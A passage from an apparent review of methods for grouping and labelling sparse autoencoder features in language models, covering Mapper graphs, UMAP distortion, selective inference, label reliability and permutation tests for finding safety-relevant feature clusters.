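Jakob Hansen of BluelightAI later reported the most useful finding from GPT-2 small in a comment. His public notebook builds the graph from decoder vectors instead of correlations, and in it he noticed a large group of "previous token" features, which are active on a token because of the token just before it. He found that the automatic explanations of these features were mostly wrong. For example, a feature might be active on whatever follows "San". Its strongest examples would then be "Francisco", "Diego" and "Antonio", and a language model's explanation might well be "Spanish first names".

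Hansen suggests two reasons why the features might be grouped together. A single attention head, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens, may produce or read all of them, or the model may reserve part of the residual stream for this kind of information. He had not checked either explanation. The first would be easy to test by switching off the suspected head and seeing whether the whole group stops activating.

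An overseer who searched the dictionary by label would probably never find this group, because the labels describe something else. The graph could reveal the group because it did not use labels. Any other clustering of the decoder vectors would have the same advantage, so the finding is a good reason to examine the vectors but a weaker reason to use Mapper.

### Stock phrases in a truthfulness benchmark

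In BluelightAI's *Using TDA and Sparse Autoencoders to Evaluate TruthfulQA*, Hansen analyzed TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. An earlier analysis with Cobalt had found five groups of questions on which a model did badly. Hansen ran the questions through Gemma-2-2b and collected the activations of 131,072 features from four layers on nearly 40,000 tokens. He then used Cobalt to group the features and looked for the feature groups most distinctive of each kind of failure.

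Many of the feature groups marked stock phrases. On questions designed to conflate two famous people with the same first name, one group was active on the recurring words "His/her name is" and another on pairs of occupations. The same few people also recur in the questions, with five each about Donald Trump and Elon Musk.

Anyone can confirm these findings by counting phrases in the questions, so they don't need a null model or an intervention. But they concern the benchmark and reveal little about how the model represents truth. Hansen's suggestion that the model may be especially error-prone on comparisons is more speculative, because he found many comparisons among the failed questions but gives no error rate for comparisons in the benchmark as a whole.

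### Transcoder features and their supposed ancestry

In December 2025 BluelightAI released cross-layer transcoders for two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B. *Introducing Cross-Layer Transcoders for Qwen3* reports 20,480 features per layer, or about 573,000 across 28 layers, and training on roughly 750 million tokens. The company drew separate graphs from encoder vectors, decoder vectors and co-activation. A group of features that appeared in all three graphs would be less likely to depend on the choice of distance, but the announcement does not compare the graphs.

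The most ambitious use of these graphs is BluelightAI's *Mapping Concept Evolution*, from February 2026, which tries to trace how a concept develops from layer to layer in Qwen3-0.6B. The procedure has four steps:

1. Pick a target group of two to five features from the co-activation graph of one layer.
2. Average their encoder vectors.
3. Search all earlier layers for the features with the largest positive virtual weights to this average.
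4. Keep only features that are active on more than one token in 10,000.

A virtual weight measures how strongly one feature can push another through the residual stream. In a cross-layer transcoder, the weight from an earlier feature i to the target group is

wᵢ = ē · Σₘ dᵢ⁽ᵐ⁾

where ē is the average encoder vector and dᵢ⁽ᵐ⁾ is the decoder vector that feature i has for layer m. The sum runs from the feature's own layer to the last one before the target.

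One target was a group of three features in layer 12 that respond to software exceptions, the errors that a program is written to catch. The search led back to features for fixing and intercepting problems in layer 11, for validating results in layer 10, and for mild and severe illness in layer 9. BluelightAI concludes that the model builds its concept of a software exception on real-world severity. Another target was the phrase "one step further" in layer 23. The search found features for physical movement in layer 17 and for comparisons such as "30x more powerful" in layer 20. For "step in the right direction", it found a feature that responds to palindromes, which BluelightAI takes as a sign of directionality.

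The palindromes suggest that readers have a lot of freedom in interpreting a lineage. A search back from layer 12 covers more than 200,000 features, and whatever the target, some of them will have large weights to it. The reader then chooses among the top results and decides what they have in common. A simple control would be to test whether readers can match several lineages to their targets.

Large virtual weights also don't show that one feature affects another in practice. If a feature for severe illness is inactive when the model reads a line of Java, it contributes nothing to the exception features on that line, however large the weights. It may be weakly active on error messages, so the link could be real, but the post shows only examples of strong activation. Suppressing the severity features while the model reads code would show whether they affect the exception features. The method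 uses the graph only in its first step, and the rest would work equally well on a group of features from any other source.

Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026) deal with part of this problem in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*. They link SAE features in layer 20 of a Gemma model to SAE features in layer 21 through the features of a transcoder. They weight each link by how active its source, transcoder and target features are on a given text, so a link between two features that are never active in the same text drops out. The remaining links are better candidates for an intervention, though they are still not proof of cause and effect.

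BluelightAI can test what a group of features does by removing it from the model. In its *Circuit Tracing with the Qwen3 Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Hansen gave Qwen3-1.7B a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2010, and the model answered "Barack" with 74% probability. When he removed a group of features for years around 2010, the model named various other presidents, none from the 2010s. Without the features for "president", it produced filler words. This is good evidence that the groups do roughly what their names suggest, although the post reports no comparison with random groups of the same size. But Hansen found these groups by tracing what influenced the model's answer to that one prompt, and nobody has yet run the same removal test on a group from a Cobalt graph.

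### Holonomy, proposed and measured

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* asked for an account of feature geometry. One response is *Feature Geometry, Topology, and Holonomy in Wide Data*, a post submitted to the forum LessWrong. It makes the same case for graphs of features as BluelightAI does, without mentioning the company, and then proposes adding holonomy. LessWrong automatically rejected the post under its ban on text written with language models.

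Holonomy is the twist that something picks up when carried around a loop. Someone who carries an arrow from the North Pole to the equator, a quarter of the way around it and back to the pole, keeping the arrow as straight as possible, ends up with it turned by 90 degrees. The proposal treats a feature's meaning like the arrow. For example, a feature for "attack" might mean nearly the same thing in military and sports texts, in sports and chess texts, and in chess and military history texts. If the small adjustments at each step don't cancel out around the loop, no single definition fits everywhere. The post contains no data and doesn't specify how to translate a meaning from one group of features to the next, so nobody can test the proposal as it stands.

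*Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (Richards, 2026) tested a related idea, the prediction that holonomy in Gemma-2-2b would be greatest in planes spanned by two features that are active at the time. Richards fixed the hypothesis, the analysis and the decision rule before looking at the measurements. At each of 390 activation vectors from layer 12, he carried a pair of directions around a tiny loop, with lengths and angles defined by the model's next layer, and measured the rotation per unit of area.

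The result was the opposite of the prediction. Planes with two active features had about 25% less holonomy than planes with one active and one inactive feature (95% interval: 14% to 36% less). Richards does not claim that meaning reduces holonomy, because the two kinds of plane may differ in other ways, such as how strongly their features are active. He also measured something different from what the LessWrong post proposes, and only in one layer with one dictionary. Still, a plausible prediction written down in advance turned out to be wrong, which is a reason for caution about the many interpretations of feature graphs that nobody has tested this way.

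### SAE Semantic Explorer

Yan and colleagues' tool, SAE Semantic Explorer, covers about 65,000 features in each of the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2b. It displays only those related to a list of concepts, because many features are of poor quality or mix unrelated concepts. One list has 1,448 everyday objects in 53 categories. The other, compiled with the help of a language model, has 1,683 topics from eight academic disciplines.

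For each concept, a text-embedding model turns the concept's name and each feature's automatic explanation into vectors, and the tool keeps the features whose explanations have a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the name. It then displays these features both as a UMAP picture, which distorts distances, and as a ball mapper graph.

For the everyday objects, the UMAP picture showed one dense cluster in early layers, two large clusters in the middle layers, and a more unified shape again in late layers. Yan and colleagues suggest that the model starts with broad representations, specialises them and then integrates them. The ball mapper graphs of the middle layers showed many smaller clusters instead of two. The clusters for academic topics changed less from layer to layer.

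The smaller clusters could come from the tool's limit of five features per node, which it enforces by shrinking the radius. Suppose the radius starts at a cosine distance of 0.5, and the layer contains six near-duplicate features with similarities of 0.9 to one another. A ball centred on any of them holds all six until the radius drops below 0.1, which takes 16 reductions of 10%. If the whole layer shares one radius, as in ordinary ball mapper, a separate family of features with similarities of 0.8 will by then have broken up into isolated nodes. A few near-duplicates can therefore make a whole layer look fragmented, and they are likely to occur because feature splitting produces them. Comparing layers would require using the same radius in each, or at least reporting the radius used.

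The retrieval step could produce several of the other findings. Yan and colleagues note that the food features overlap with those for breakfast and dessert, but these categories share many concepts, so the tool would retrieve some of the same features for each regardless of their decoder vectors. They also found a node with features for sugar, honey and bees, which they interpret as a boundary between food and animals. A feature whose explanation mentions both bees and honey may well pass the threshold for both words, and would then count as both food and animal before the tool drew the graph. A search for "fox" returned features for Fox News in successive layers. Yan and colleagues take this as a sign that local relationships persist, but a search for explanations that resemble "fox" is likely to return Fox News in any layer that has such a feature.

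The contrast between food and electronic devices is more convincing. The two categories were mixed in layer 0 and clearly separated in layer 25, in both the UMAP picture and the ball mapper graph. Features were assigned to categories by retrieval, which doesn't use their decoder vectors, so retrieval is unlikely to have caused the separation. It might have contributed to the mixing in layer 0, where a feature for the word "apple" could count as food even when the text is about computers. One could test the separation without a graph by counting how often a feature's nearest neighbour belongs to the same category, and comparing this with shuffled category labels in every layer.

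Yan and colleagues also traced a path of overlapping balls between mathematics and computer science. The paper's text and caption describe the path in opposite directions, and both are fair because the edges have no direction and there is no lens whose value could rise along the path. A path exists between any two nodes in the same component, so this one would be more interesting if it were shorter than paths between less related subjects, or if it passed through topics that belong to both, such as logic, more often than chance would predict.

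These results support the modest conclusion that features with similar decoder vectors often have related meanings and that some categories are better separated in late layers. Yan and colleagues examined 26 dictionaries, one per layer, but these don't count as replications because neighbouring layers share most of the residual stream, and the researchers used the same kind of automatic explanation to select features in every layer.

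### What simpler tools find

SAE Semantic Explorer gives as one example a node with three features for music albums. Two of them are each other's nearest neighbours among the original vectors, but UMAP drew them apart. Ball mapper corrected this error, but a list of nearest neighbours would have done so too, without a drawing or a radius. The tool already highlights the three nearest features whenever a user clicks on one.

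Ordinary clustering also groups features, and it produces more groups. The pipeline in *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) scores each pair of features by how much knowing whether one is active reveals about the other. It keeps the strongest 1% of pairs as a network and splits the network into densely connected communities using the standard Leiden method. This produced 814 groups of at least four features. BluelightAI objects that clustering forces each feature into a single group, whereas Mapper's groups can overlap. This difference matters because a feature for honey arguably belongs with both food and insects, but lists of nearest neighbours can overlap too.

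*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) groups features from a driving model by single-linkage clustering, which is equivalent to persistent homology in dimension 0. The researchers connected two features if the correlation between their activations was at least 0.35, and kept every connected component with three or more features. This produced four groups, with 64, 36, 34 and 27 features. A second algorithm, which uses no threshold, put 94.3% of the features in the same groups. The groups also matched the car's intended route and its speed, neither of which the researchers had used to form them. These two checks give the four groups better support than any region of the BluelightAI or Yan graphs, though the second algorithm used the same dictionary and data.

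The choice of distance probably matters more than the choice between a Mapper graph and a clustering. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) compares how well five similarity measures recover groups of features that together represent one concept. Decoder cosine similarity, which SAE Semantic Explorer uses, and the correlation between activation strengths both failed. The best measures were the probability that one feature is active given that another is, and Ising couplings, which estimate how strongly two features influence each other's activity after accounting for all the others. With these measures, the researchers found groups for temperature, colours and political bias.

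*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026), a study of SAEs on models of gene activity in cells, came to a similar view of decoder vectors. The average cosine similarity between 4,608 decoder vectors was 0.0007, so the researchers drew the co-activation network instead, where each group of features formed a visible region. But an average near zero doesn't rule out a few families of similar vectors, because they would barely change it, and Hansen's previous-token features did come from decoder vectors.

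Other tools organise features by their explanations. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) present one such tool, Concept Explorer, in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*. It covers 36,864 features from one layer of SmolLM2, a small language model. A language model wrote an explanation for each feature from the 16 passages on which it was most active, and a text-embedding model turned these explanations into vectors. The tool arranges the vectors with a hierarchical form of UMAP, so a user can start with, for example, a few hundred landmarks and zoom in on the features around any of them. Each point represents the text of an explanation, so decoder vectors and co-activation do not affect the map.

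Marcílio-Jr and Eler describe one example, in which they found a region for punctuation with a rare feature for dashes inside it, and a group of 20 features for symbols and markers. That group included a cluster for placeholders such as double angle brackets. However, the prompt used to generate the explanations marked the active token with double angle brackets, and several explanations treat them as part of the original text, so at least some of this cluster probably comes from the prompt. Marcílio-Jr and Eler used no null model, second dictionary or intervention, and their example shows mainly that features with similar explanations end up close together, which the method guarantees. Concept Explorer would probably also scatter the previous-token features across the map, since their explanations are wrong in different ways.

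*ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that also starts from explanations but lets the user steer a feature and see how the model's output changes. This check is more valuable than a better layout because it can show that a label is wrong. SAEfarer, a more recent tool for text classifiers, ranks features by how closely they are associated with the model's predictions and errors. When Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini tested it with five doctoral students in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), one student wanted to find groups of related features, and another wanted groups of features that are active together and associated with errors. Both wanted the kind of grouping that Mapper-type graphs offer, but the second student also wanted the groups tied to a measurable outcome.

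Winnicki and colleagues come closest to providing such an outcome for a graph of features. They drew a co-occurrence graph from a biology textbook, in which the strength of a link is the number of sentences where both features are active divided by the number where at least one is. (For features A and C in the earlier example, with documents in place of sentences, this is 90/110, or 0.82.) They checked the graph against the book's chapters and found that features from the same chapter were in the same region. This is a better standard than whether a region makes sense to the person who drew the graph, because someone else had divided the book into chapters.

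However, the match is partly a result of how the features were selected before the graph was drawn. One of several criteria favoured features concentrated in particular chapters, and features active only in the chapter on respiration, for example, are bound to co-occur mostly with one another. A fairer test would keep the graph and check whether its regions also match the chapters of a different biology textbook.

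## How pictures and labels produce false discoveries

Mistakes like the one in Winnicki and colleagues' chapter comparison are easy to make with any picture of high-dimensional data. The picture may misplace the points. The analyst may test a group on the same data used to find it, or change the settings until the result makes a good story. Both people and language models can find a plausible name for almost any group. Researchers have studied all four problems, though mostly outside work on feature dictionaries.

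### Neighbours on the page and in the data

Biologists who measure the activity of thousands of genes in single cells usually view the results in two dimensions, using UMAP or an older method, t-SNE. Both try to keep each point close to its nearest neighbours. To test this, Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the full data with its 30 nearest in the picture. They used Jaccard distance, which is 0 for identical sets and 1 for sets with nothing in common. The average was consistently above 0.7, which corresponds to fewer than 14 shared neighbours out of 30.

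The pictures also preserved broader relationships poorly. Rankings of cell types by their distance from one another had a correlation of 0.4 or less between the pictures and the full data. Among small groups of cells whose members were all equally far apart, some were tightly packed in the full data and others were widely spread, but the two kinds looked the same in the UMAP picture.

Some distortion is unavoidable. By their estimate, preserving all the distances between 10,000 cells to within 20% takes at least 1,842 dimensions. The same formula gives about 1,940 for a dictionary of 16,384 features, not far below the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2b's decoder vectors. These are worst-case figures. Data close to a plane need far fewer dimensions, but decoder vectors are far from planar.

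The distortion can also change a conclusion. Chari and Pachter used two methods to merge two sets of pancreas cells. Both mixed the cells about equally well in the full data, but in the UMAP pictures one seemed to have mixed them well and the other hardly at all.

To make their point, they trained a network to arrange cells in the shape of an elephant. The elephant did about as well as UMAP and t-SNE on two measures of quality. Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced this result but rejected the conclusion, because both measures concern distances, which UMAP and t-SNE are not designed to preserve. They looked at each cell's ten nearest neighbours in the picture. With UMAP and t-SNE, more than 90% of these neighbours were the same type as the cell, compared with less than 62% for the elephant. Fewer than 40% of the neighbours in the UMAP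 and t-SNE pictures were also among the cell's ten nearest neighbours in the full data.

Both sides agree that these pictures distort distances and that nobody should use them for further calculations. Chari and Pachter consider them counterproductive for exploration, while Lause and colleagues recommend them for it, provided that researchers check any idea in the full data. For large categories, Lause and colleagues have the better case. A cell type with hundreds of members still shows up as a group when most of each cell's neighbours are replaced, because the replacements usually belong to the same type. A family of seven features has too few members to supply such replacements, and an overseer would be looking for small families.

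Even a real cluster may look much stronger in a plot than it is in the data. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) proves that for any well-clustered t-SNE plot, data with arbitrarily weak clusters could have produced the same plot. In one of its examples, the plot shows two distinct clusters although the distances between data points are nearly uniform, much as they are between decoder vectors. The theorem doesn't cover UMAP, but a UMAP plot that shows safety-relevant features close together is still only a reason to check the original vectors.

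Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, reviewed 136 papers on visual analysis tools, of which 75 used t-SNE and 31 used UMAP. They consider both methods suitable for finding neighbours, outliers and clusters, but not for comparing distances or densities, and found that many papers made such comparisons with them anyway. 44% of the papers did not give a reason for their choice of method. Of 12 researchers they interviewed, three said they used UMAP because an alternative might draw criticism from reviewers.

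Mapper avoids only part of the problem. Its edges come from the original distances, but drawing the graph still requires choosing where to place the nodes. SAE Semantic Explorer, the feature browser by Yan and colleagues, can place each node at the average UMAP position of its features, which reintroduces the distortion. In its other layout, the distance between two unconnected nodes has no meaning.

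*Explainable Mapper* (Yan, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2025) describes a related tool for word embeddings, the vectors a language model uses to represent each word in its context. An example in the 2026 version (Yan and colleagues) shows how much the grouping of words depends on the type of picture. Principal component analysis put "my", "your" and "our" in one mixed region and "her", "his" and "their" in another. UMAP split the same six words into five clusters, and Mapper joined them all in one component.

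### Testing groups on the data that formed them

Suppose an analyst draws 100 numbers from a standard bell curve, calls the upper half one cluster and the lower half another, and tests whether their averages differ. The averages will be about 1.6 apart. The standard error for two groups of 50 chosen in advance is 0.2, so the difference is eight standard errors and the p-value is far below one in a trillion. The difference arises because the analyst sorted the numbers before grouping them, and the data contain no clusters.

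In *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) showed that clustering algorithms cause the same error. They generated 2,000 datasets of 100 structureless points and used an algorithm to divide each dataset into three clusters. A classical test applied to two of the clusters gave p-values that were far too small.

The p-values were still far too small when the researchers clustered one part of the data, assigned each remaining point to a cluster by its three nearest neighbours, and tested only those remaining points. A point on the left joins the left-hand cluster because of its position, so the clusters are bound to differ among the remaining points too.

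They solve this by comparing the observed gap only with gaps that would have led the algorithm to form the same clusters. In one of their examples, the centres of two clusters are 4 apart. If the clusters are moved together or apart, the algorithm still finds them as long as the gap is at least 2.8. The classical p-value is the probability that noise produces a gap of 4 or more. The corrected p-value is that probability divided by the probability that noise produces a gap of 2.8 or more, so it is larger than the classical one. *Selective inference for k-means clustering* (Chen and Witten, 2022) extended the approach to k-means, and *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (2023) covers comparisons of two clusters on one measured variable.

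These tests are for specific clustering algorithms and assume normally distributed noise, so they don't directly apply to a Mapper graph of features. For a co-activation graph, it is simpler to form the groups on one set of documents and test them on a second, unrelated set. Splitting the features instead of the documents would repeat the mistake that Gao and colleagues describe.

Decoder vectors have no second set of coordinates to hold out for testing. If the nodes were built from these vectors, finding that features in the same node have more similar vectors than features in different nodes proves nothing. The nodes have to be tested against something else, such as the effects of steering the features.

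### Three settings, three stories

An analyst who tries 20 independent settings, each with a 5% chance of producing a striking pattern from noise, has a 64% chance of finding at least one such pattern. In Mapper, combining five lenses, six interval counts and four overlaps produces 120 graphs. Many of these will be similar, so they don't provide 120 independent chances of a false pattern, but Loughrey and colleagues selected entirely different patients when they used random lenses.

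The supplement to *Explainable Mapper* shows how the interpretation of a Mapper graph can change with the number of intervals used to draw it. Yan and colleagues trained BERT, an older language model, to distinguish the roles that prepositions and possessives play in a sentence, then drew Mapper graphs of its last layer with 20, 50 and 80 intervals. With 20 intervals, words labelled as social relations, originators and agents all fell into one component. With 50, the originators separated from the other two groups, and with 80 all three were almost completely separate. When a language model described the components that the researchers highlighted, it emphasized origin at 20 intervals, social relations at 50 and ownership at 80.

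Elsewhere in the supplement, a ball mapper graph of the last layer again has the three roles in one component. Yan and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has difficulty telling the roles apart, but the graph with 80 intervals would lead to the opposite conclusion. Counting how often the model assigns the wrong role would easily settle the disagreement without a graph.

Publishing the results for every setting would let readers see how many settings support a finding. Researchers in neighbouring fields rarely do this. Jeon and colleagues found that almost none of the studies they examined reported settings for their projections. Another safeguard is to choose the settings before looking at any labels. In *MOUNTAINEER*, a Mapper tool for comparing explanations of model predictions, Solunke, Guardieiro and colleagues (2024) select settings automatically by the stability of the graph.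 They did so partly because the practitioners they consulted worried that differences between graphs might reflect poor settings.

### Almost any group can have a name

A convincing label is weak evidence that a feature or group is real. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) trained SAEs while restricting either the feature directions or their activation patterns to random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

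The scores are also unreliable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) studied about 250 features in each of two models. One language model explained each feature, and another scored how well the explanation predicted the feature's activity. The researchers then repeated this with other passages, explainers and wordings.

Reliability here is the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between features, where 1 is perfect. Even with the most stable of the four scoring methods, reliability across random draws of passages from the same body of text was only 0.18 and 0.07 in the two models. With three of the methods, the ten best-explained features in two draws overlapped about as little as random choices would. Average scores hardly changed between draws, so reporting only averages would hide the problem. An analyst who keeps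 only the best-explained features before drawing a graph may therefore be keeping an almost random selection.

Explanations contain some information about a feature's quality. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compares features that reappear when an SAE is retrained with features that do not. A language model could tell the two kinds apart with 88% accuracy from their explanations alone. Among reasonably accurate explanations, 39% of those for unstable features contained the word "substring", compared with 11% of those for stable features.

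*Explainable Mapper* has a built-in check on the names that a language model gives to parts of a graph. For a node, it works as follows:

1. A language model reads the node's words in their sentences and describes what they have in common.
2. It writes five variants of each sentence, rephrasing it or changing one other word.
3. The tool computes the word's embedding in each variant and keeps the variants that stay close to the node.
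4. The language model describes the node again, using only these variants.
5. The cosine similarity between the two descriptions gives a consistency score.

This check can expose a description that depends on incidental details in a few sentences. But the same language model writes both descriptions from nearly the same text, so it will probably repeat any natural misreading. The third step also discards the variants that leave the node, although the proportion that leave would be useful to know. Van der Ben and colleagues found that explanations stay similar even when their scores vary a lot, which weakens the case for a check based on similarity.

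Yan and colleagues stress that the consistency score measures robustness, not correctness. In their study with six experts, one expert compared two components containing the word "resource" and guessed that one concerned island countries and the other mainland countries. The language model instead described one as about "abundance or lack" and the other as about "scarcity", which the expert found hard to tell apart. The consistency score was 0.92. On a second look, the expert also found island countries in the supposed mainland component, so neither interpretation fitted well.

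The experts accepted the machine's description in 19 of 26 cases. A breakdown in the supplement suggests that acceptance depended on what they had thought beforehand. Experts with a specific hypothesis accepted 4 of 7 descriptions, while those with a vague idea or none accepted 15 of 19. The numbers are small, but they fit the idea that a fluent description is most persuasive to someone with nothing to compare it with.

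Some prompts are also leading. To explain a path through the graph, the tool instructs the language model to summarise how word usage evolves from node to node. The model will probably describe an evolution even if the nodes are in random order, but nobody has reported testing this. On one path for the word "since", the model described a shift from temporal to causal uses, with a consistency score of 0.8, while the paper's caption describes a shift in the opposite direction.

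*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a stricter procedure for single features. Two language models write explanations from one set of articles, and each tests the other's explanations on a separate set. Some negative examples are passages that activate a feature with a similar decoder vector, so a vague explanation fails.

The same idea would work for a node of 50 features. One language model could name the node from 25 of them, and another could use the name to try to pick out the other 25 from a list that also contains features from neighbouring nodes. The test should also be run on random groups of 50 features, without telling either model which groups are random. If the random groups do about as well, the names are not evidence that the graph has found meaningful groups. For single features, the perturbation check could be more direct than in *Explainable Mapper*.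 It could rewrite the passages on which a feature is active and count how often the feature stays active.

### How many safety nodes chance produces

Suppose a dictionary has 16,384 features, of which 32 have safety-relevant labels, and an analyst draws a Mapper graph with 400 nodes of 50 features each. The average number of labelled features in a node is

λ = 50 × 32 / 16,384 ≈ 0.098

A node with two labelled features therefore has about 20 times the expected number. If the labels are scattered at random, the Poisson approximation gives the probability of two or more in a particular node:

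P ≈ 1 − e^(−λ) (1 + λ) ≈ 0.0045

In a graph of 400 nodes, an analyst should expect one or two apparent safety nodes even if the labels mean nothing, although a probability of 0.0045 looks significant for a single node. The expected number is about 400 × 0.0045 = 1.8, or 1.7 by the exact formula, which accounts for drawing without replacement. Nodes with three or more labelled features are much rarer, and about 0.05 are expected per graph.

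Overlap between nodes doesn't change the expected number of false findings, but it makes them tend to occur together in neighbouring nodes. If two neighbouring nodes share half of their features and one contains two labelled features, there is about a one-in-four chance that the other contains both as well. The analyst then sees what looks like a whole safety region. Formulas that treat the nodes as independent would greatly underestimate the chance of such a region.

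Permuting the labels deals with this. The analyst keeps the graph fixed, assigns the 32 labels to random features, and counts the nodes with two or more labels, or measures the largest connected region of such nodes. After 10,000 repetitions, the p-value is roughly the share of permutations that match or exceed the real result. Every permutation uses the same overlapping nodes, so the comparison already accounts for the clumping. If the analyst picked the best of 120 graphs, they must also score each permutation on all 120 and keep the best result.

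Even this permutation test fails if the labels and the groups have a common source. Suppose an analyst labels a feature as safety-relevant when its automatic explanation contains words such as "deceive" or "poison", and the graph places features with similar explanations together. Features whose explanations share a word will then tend to share a node, even if their decoder vectors and effects differ. Permutation breaks the link between label and explanation, so the real labels will almost always beat the permuted ones. Building the graph from decoder vectors or co-activation reduces the problem but does not remove it, since neighbouring features tend to be active on related text.

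A fairer comparison would apply the same kind of keyword search to other topics, choosing 32 features whose explanations mention furniture, another 32 for weather, and so on for a hundred topics. If the furniture features gather in a few nodes as strongly as the deception features do, the graph groups features by topic and the safety-relevant ones are not special.

Labels from another source make a stronger test. They could come from steering, or from passages not used to build the graph, as long as whoever assigns them has not seen the graph. The analyst would fix the graph and the test before looking at those labels.

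## Statistical tests of clusters in feature dictionaries

Li and colleagues ran something close to such a test in *The Geometry of Concepts*. They grouped features by co-activation alone, then checked whether features in the same group also had similar decoder vectors. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above chance. This falls far short of settling whether feature dictionaries have clusters, because agreement above chance is easy to get.

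### Lobes found by co-activation

Their SAE comes from the public Gemma Scope collection and reads the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b. It has roughly 16,000 features, of which 41 are active on an average token. The researchers counted co-activation in 256-token blocks from the Pile, a large mixed collection of documents, using at most four blocks from each document. They counted a feature as present in a block if its activation rose above 1.

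Each pair of features then has four counts: the number of blocks with both features (m₁₁), with only the first (m₁₀), with only the second (m₀₁) and with neither (m₀₀). The phi coefficient is

φ = (m₁₁m₀₀ − m₁₀m₀₁) / √(n₁n₀n′₁n′₀)

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of blocks with and without the first feature, and n′₁ and n′₀ are the same for the second.

The choice of measure matters because most features are absent from most blocks. In the earlier example, the feature for lies in novels and the feature for false company accounts are never active in the same document, and their phi coefficient is −0.11. Their simple matching coefficient, the share of documents where both are present or both are absent, is 0.80 because 800 of the 1,000 documents contain neither. Li and colleagues tried both measures and three others, and phi gave the groups that best matched the decoder vectors. Picking the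 best of five measures inflates the result slightly, but far too little to explain it.

They formed the groups, which they call lobes, by spectral clustering. This method treats the features as a network with phi as the strength of each link, gives strongly linked features similar coordinates, and runs k-means on the coordinates. The user chooses the number of lobes, and the method returns that many even if the data have no natural divisions.

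With two lobes, one was active mostly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English lobe split into one for chat, parliamentary debates and other short text, and one for scientific papers. The researchers named the lobes by running 10,000 documents through the model and noting which lobe had the largest share of its features active in each block. They compared the results with the Pile's record of each document's source, which is a sounder basis for a name than automatic explanations. A lobe for code and mathematics appeared with all five measures, so it is the best-supported group in the paper. But with two lobes, it covers about half of the dictionary, which is too broad to be much help to an overseer looking for a few dozen features.

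Two tests compared the lobes with decoder geometry. For one, the researchers clustered the features again, using the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors, and measured how well the two sets of labels agreed:

AMI = (MI − E[MI]) / (½(H₁ + H₂) − E[MI])

MI is the mutual information, or how much knowing one set of labels reduces uncertainty about the other. E[MI] is its expected value for shuffled labels, and H₁ and H₂ are the entropies of the two sets. The adjusted mutual information (AMI) is about 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groups. The AMI for the real labels was 954 standard deviations above the mean for shuffled labels.

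For the other test, they trained a logistic regression on 80% of the features to predict a feature's lobe from its decoder vector, and scored it on the remaining 20%. Its score was 74 standard deviations higher than that of the same procedure on random vectors.

### What 954 standard deviations measure

The number of standard deviations depends on both the size of an effect and the amount of data, so with 16,000 features even a weak effect can be many standard deviations from chance. Suppose there are two lobes and two decoder clusters, all of equal size. Shuffling the labels of 16,384 features gives a mutual information with a standard deviation of about 0.00004, so 954 standard deviations is a mutual information of 0.041, or an AMI of about 0.06. This would happen if 64% of features fell in the matching cluster, compared with 50% by chance. With 20 lobes and 20 clusters of equal size, 954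 standard deviations would mean an AMI of about 0.26.

An SAE on a model of gene activity shows how weak such an effect can be. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* found that decoder vectors were more similar within co-activation groups than between them, but by only 0.075 standard deviations of the individual similarities. UMAP plots of the vectors showed no structure. Yet 4,608 features make 10.6 million pairs. If 5% of the pairs were within groups and all pairs were independent, the difference would be more than 50 standard errors from zero.

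Li and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that co-active features are spread evenly through the space of decoder vectors. Few people believed this hypothesis, since Templeton and colleagues had already found related features next to each other. Rejecting it does not show that the lobes have boundaries. If features were spread evenly along a line from pure code to pure prose, each mostly co-active with its neighbours, both clusterings would cut the line near the middle, and a logistic regression would easily tell the two halves apart. Both tests would give very large values even though the data contained no clusters.

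A better null model would keep the broad shape of the cloud and remove only the clumps. Li and colleagues used such a model, a Gaussian cloud with the same covariance, in a separate analysis of the cloud's overall shape. They first found that the variance of the decoder vectors falls off as a power law from one principal component to the next, most steeply in the middle layers. They then estimated how much lower the cloud's entropy is than the Gaussian's. A larger gap means more clumping. However, they reported a smaller gap in the middle layers and concluded that these layers are strongly clustered, although their definition implies the opposite. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, the comparison is weak support for clusters at layer 12.

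When a test counts every feature equally, its result can also depend mostly on features that hardly matter. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* reports an extreme case in which about 2.5% of an SAE's features accounted for nearly all of its total activation.

### The search for parallelograms

Li and colleagues first looked for structure at a much finer scale. If a dictionary has features for man, woman, king and queen, the step from man to woman might equal the step from king to queen, so that the four decoder vectors form a parallelogram. If the steps are parallel but differ in length, they form a trapezoid. They computed the differences between all pairs of decoder vectors and clustered them with k-means, hoping that each cluster would correspond to one relation, such as country to capital, but found mostly noise.

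To find out why, they examined the model's own activations for word pairs with known relations. These also formed poor parallelograms. In layer 0, the direction with the most variation largely tracked word length, which separated "Switzerland" from shorter words such as "Austria". They removed such distractions with linear discriminant analysis, which finds directions that separate the known relations while keeping the pairs within each relation close together, and the clusters became much tighter.

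Some of this improvement is automatic, because the method uses the labels to choose its directions. In 2,304 dimensions, it could separate a modest number of word pairs even if their labels were random. A fair test would choose the directions from some word pairs and measure the parallelograms on others. Even if the improvement persists in that test, the method doesn't help with the original search, because nobody has labelled the relations in an unexplored dictionary.

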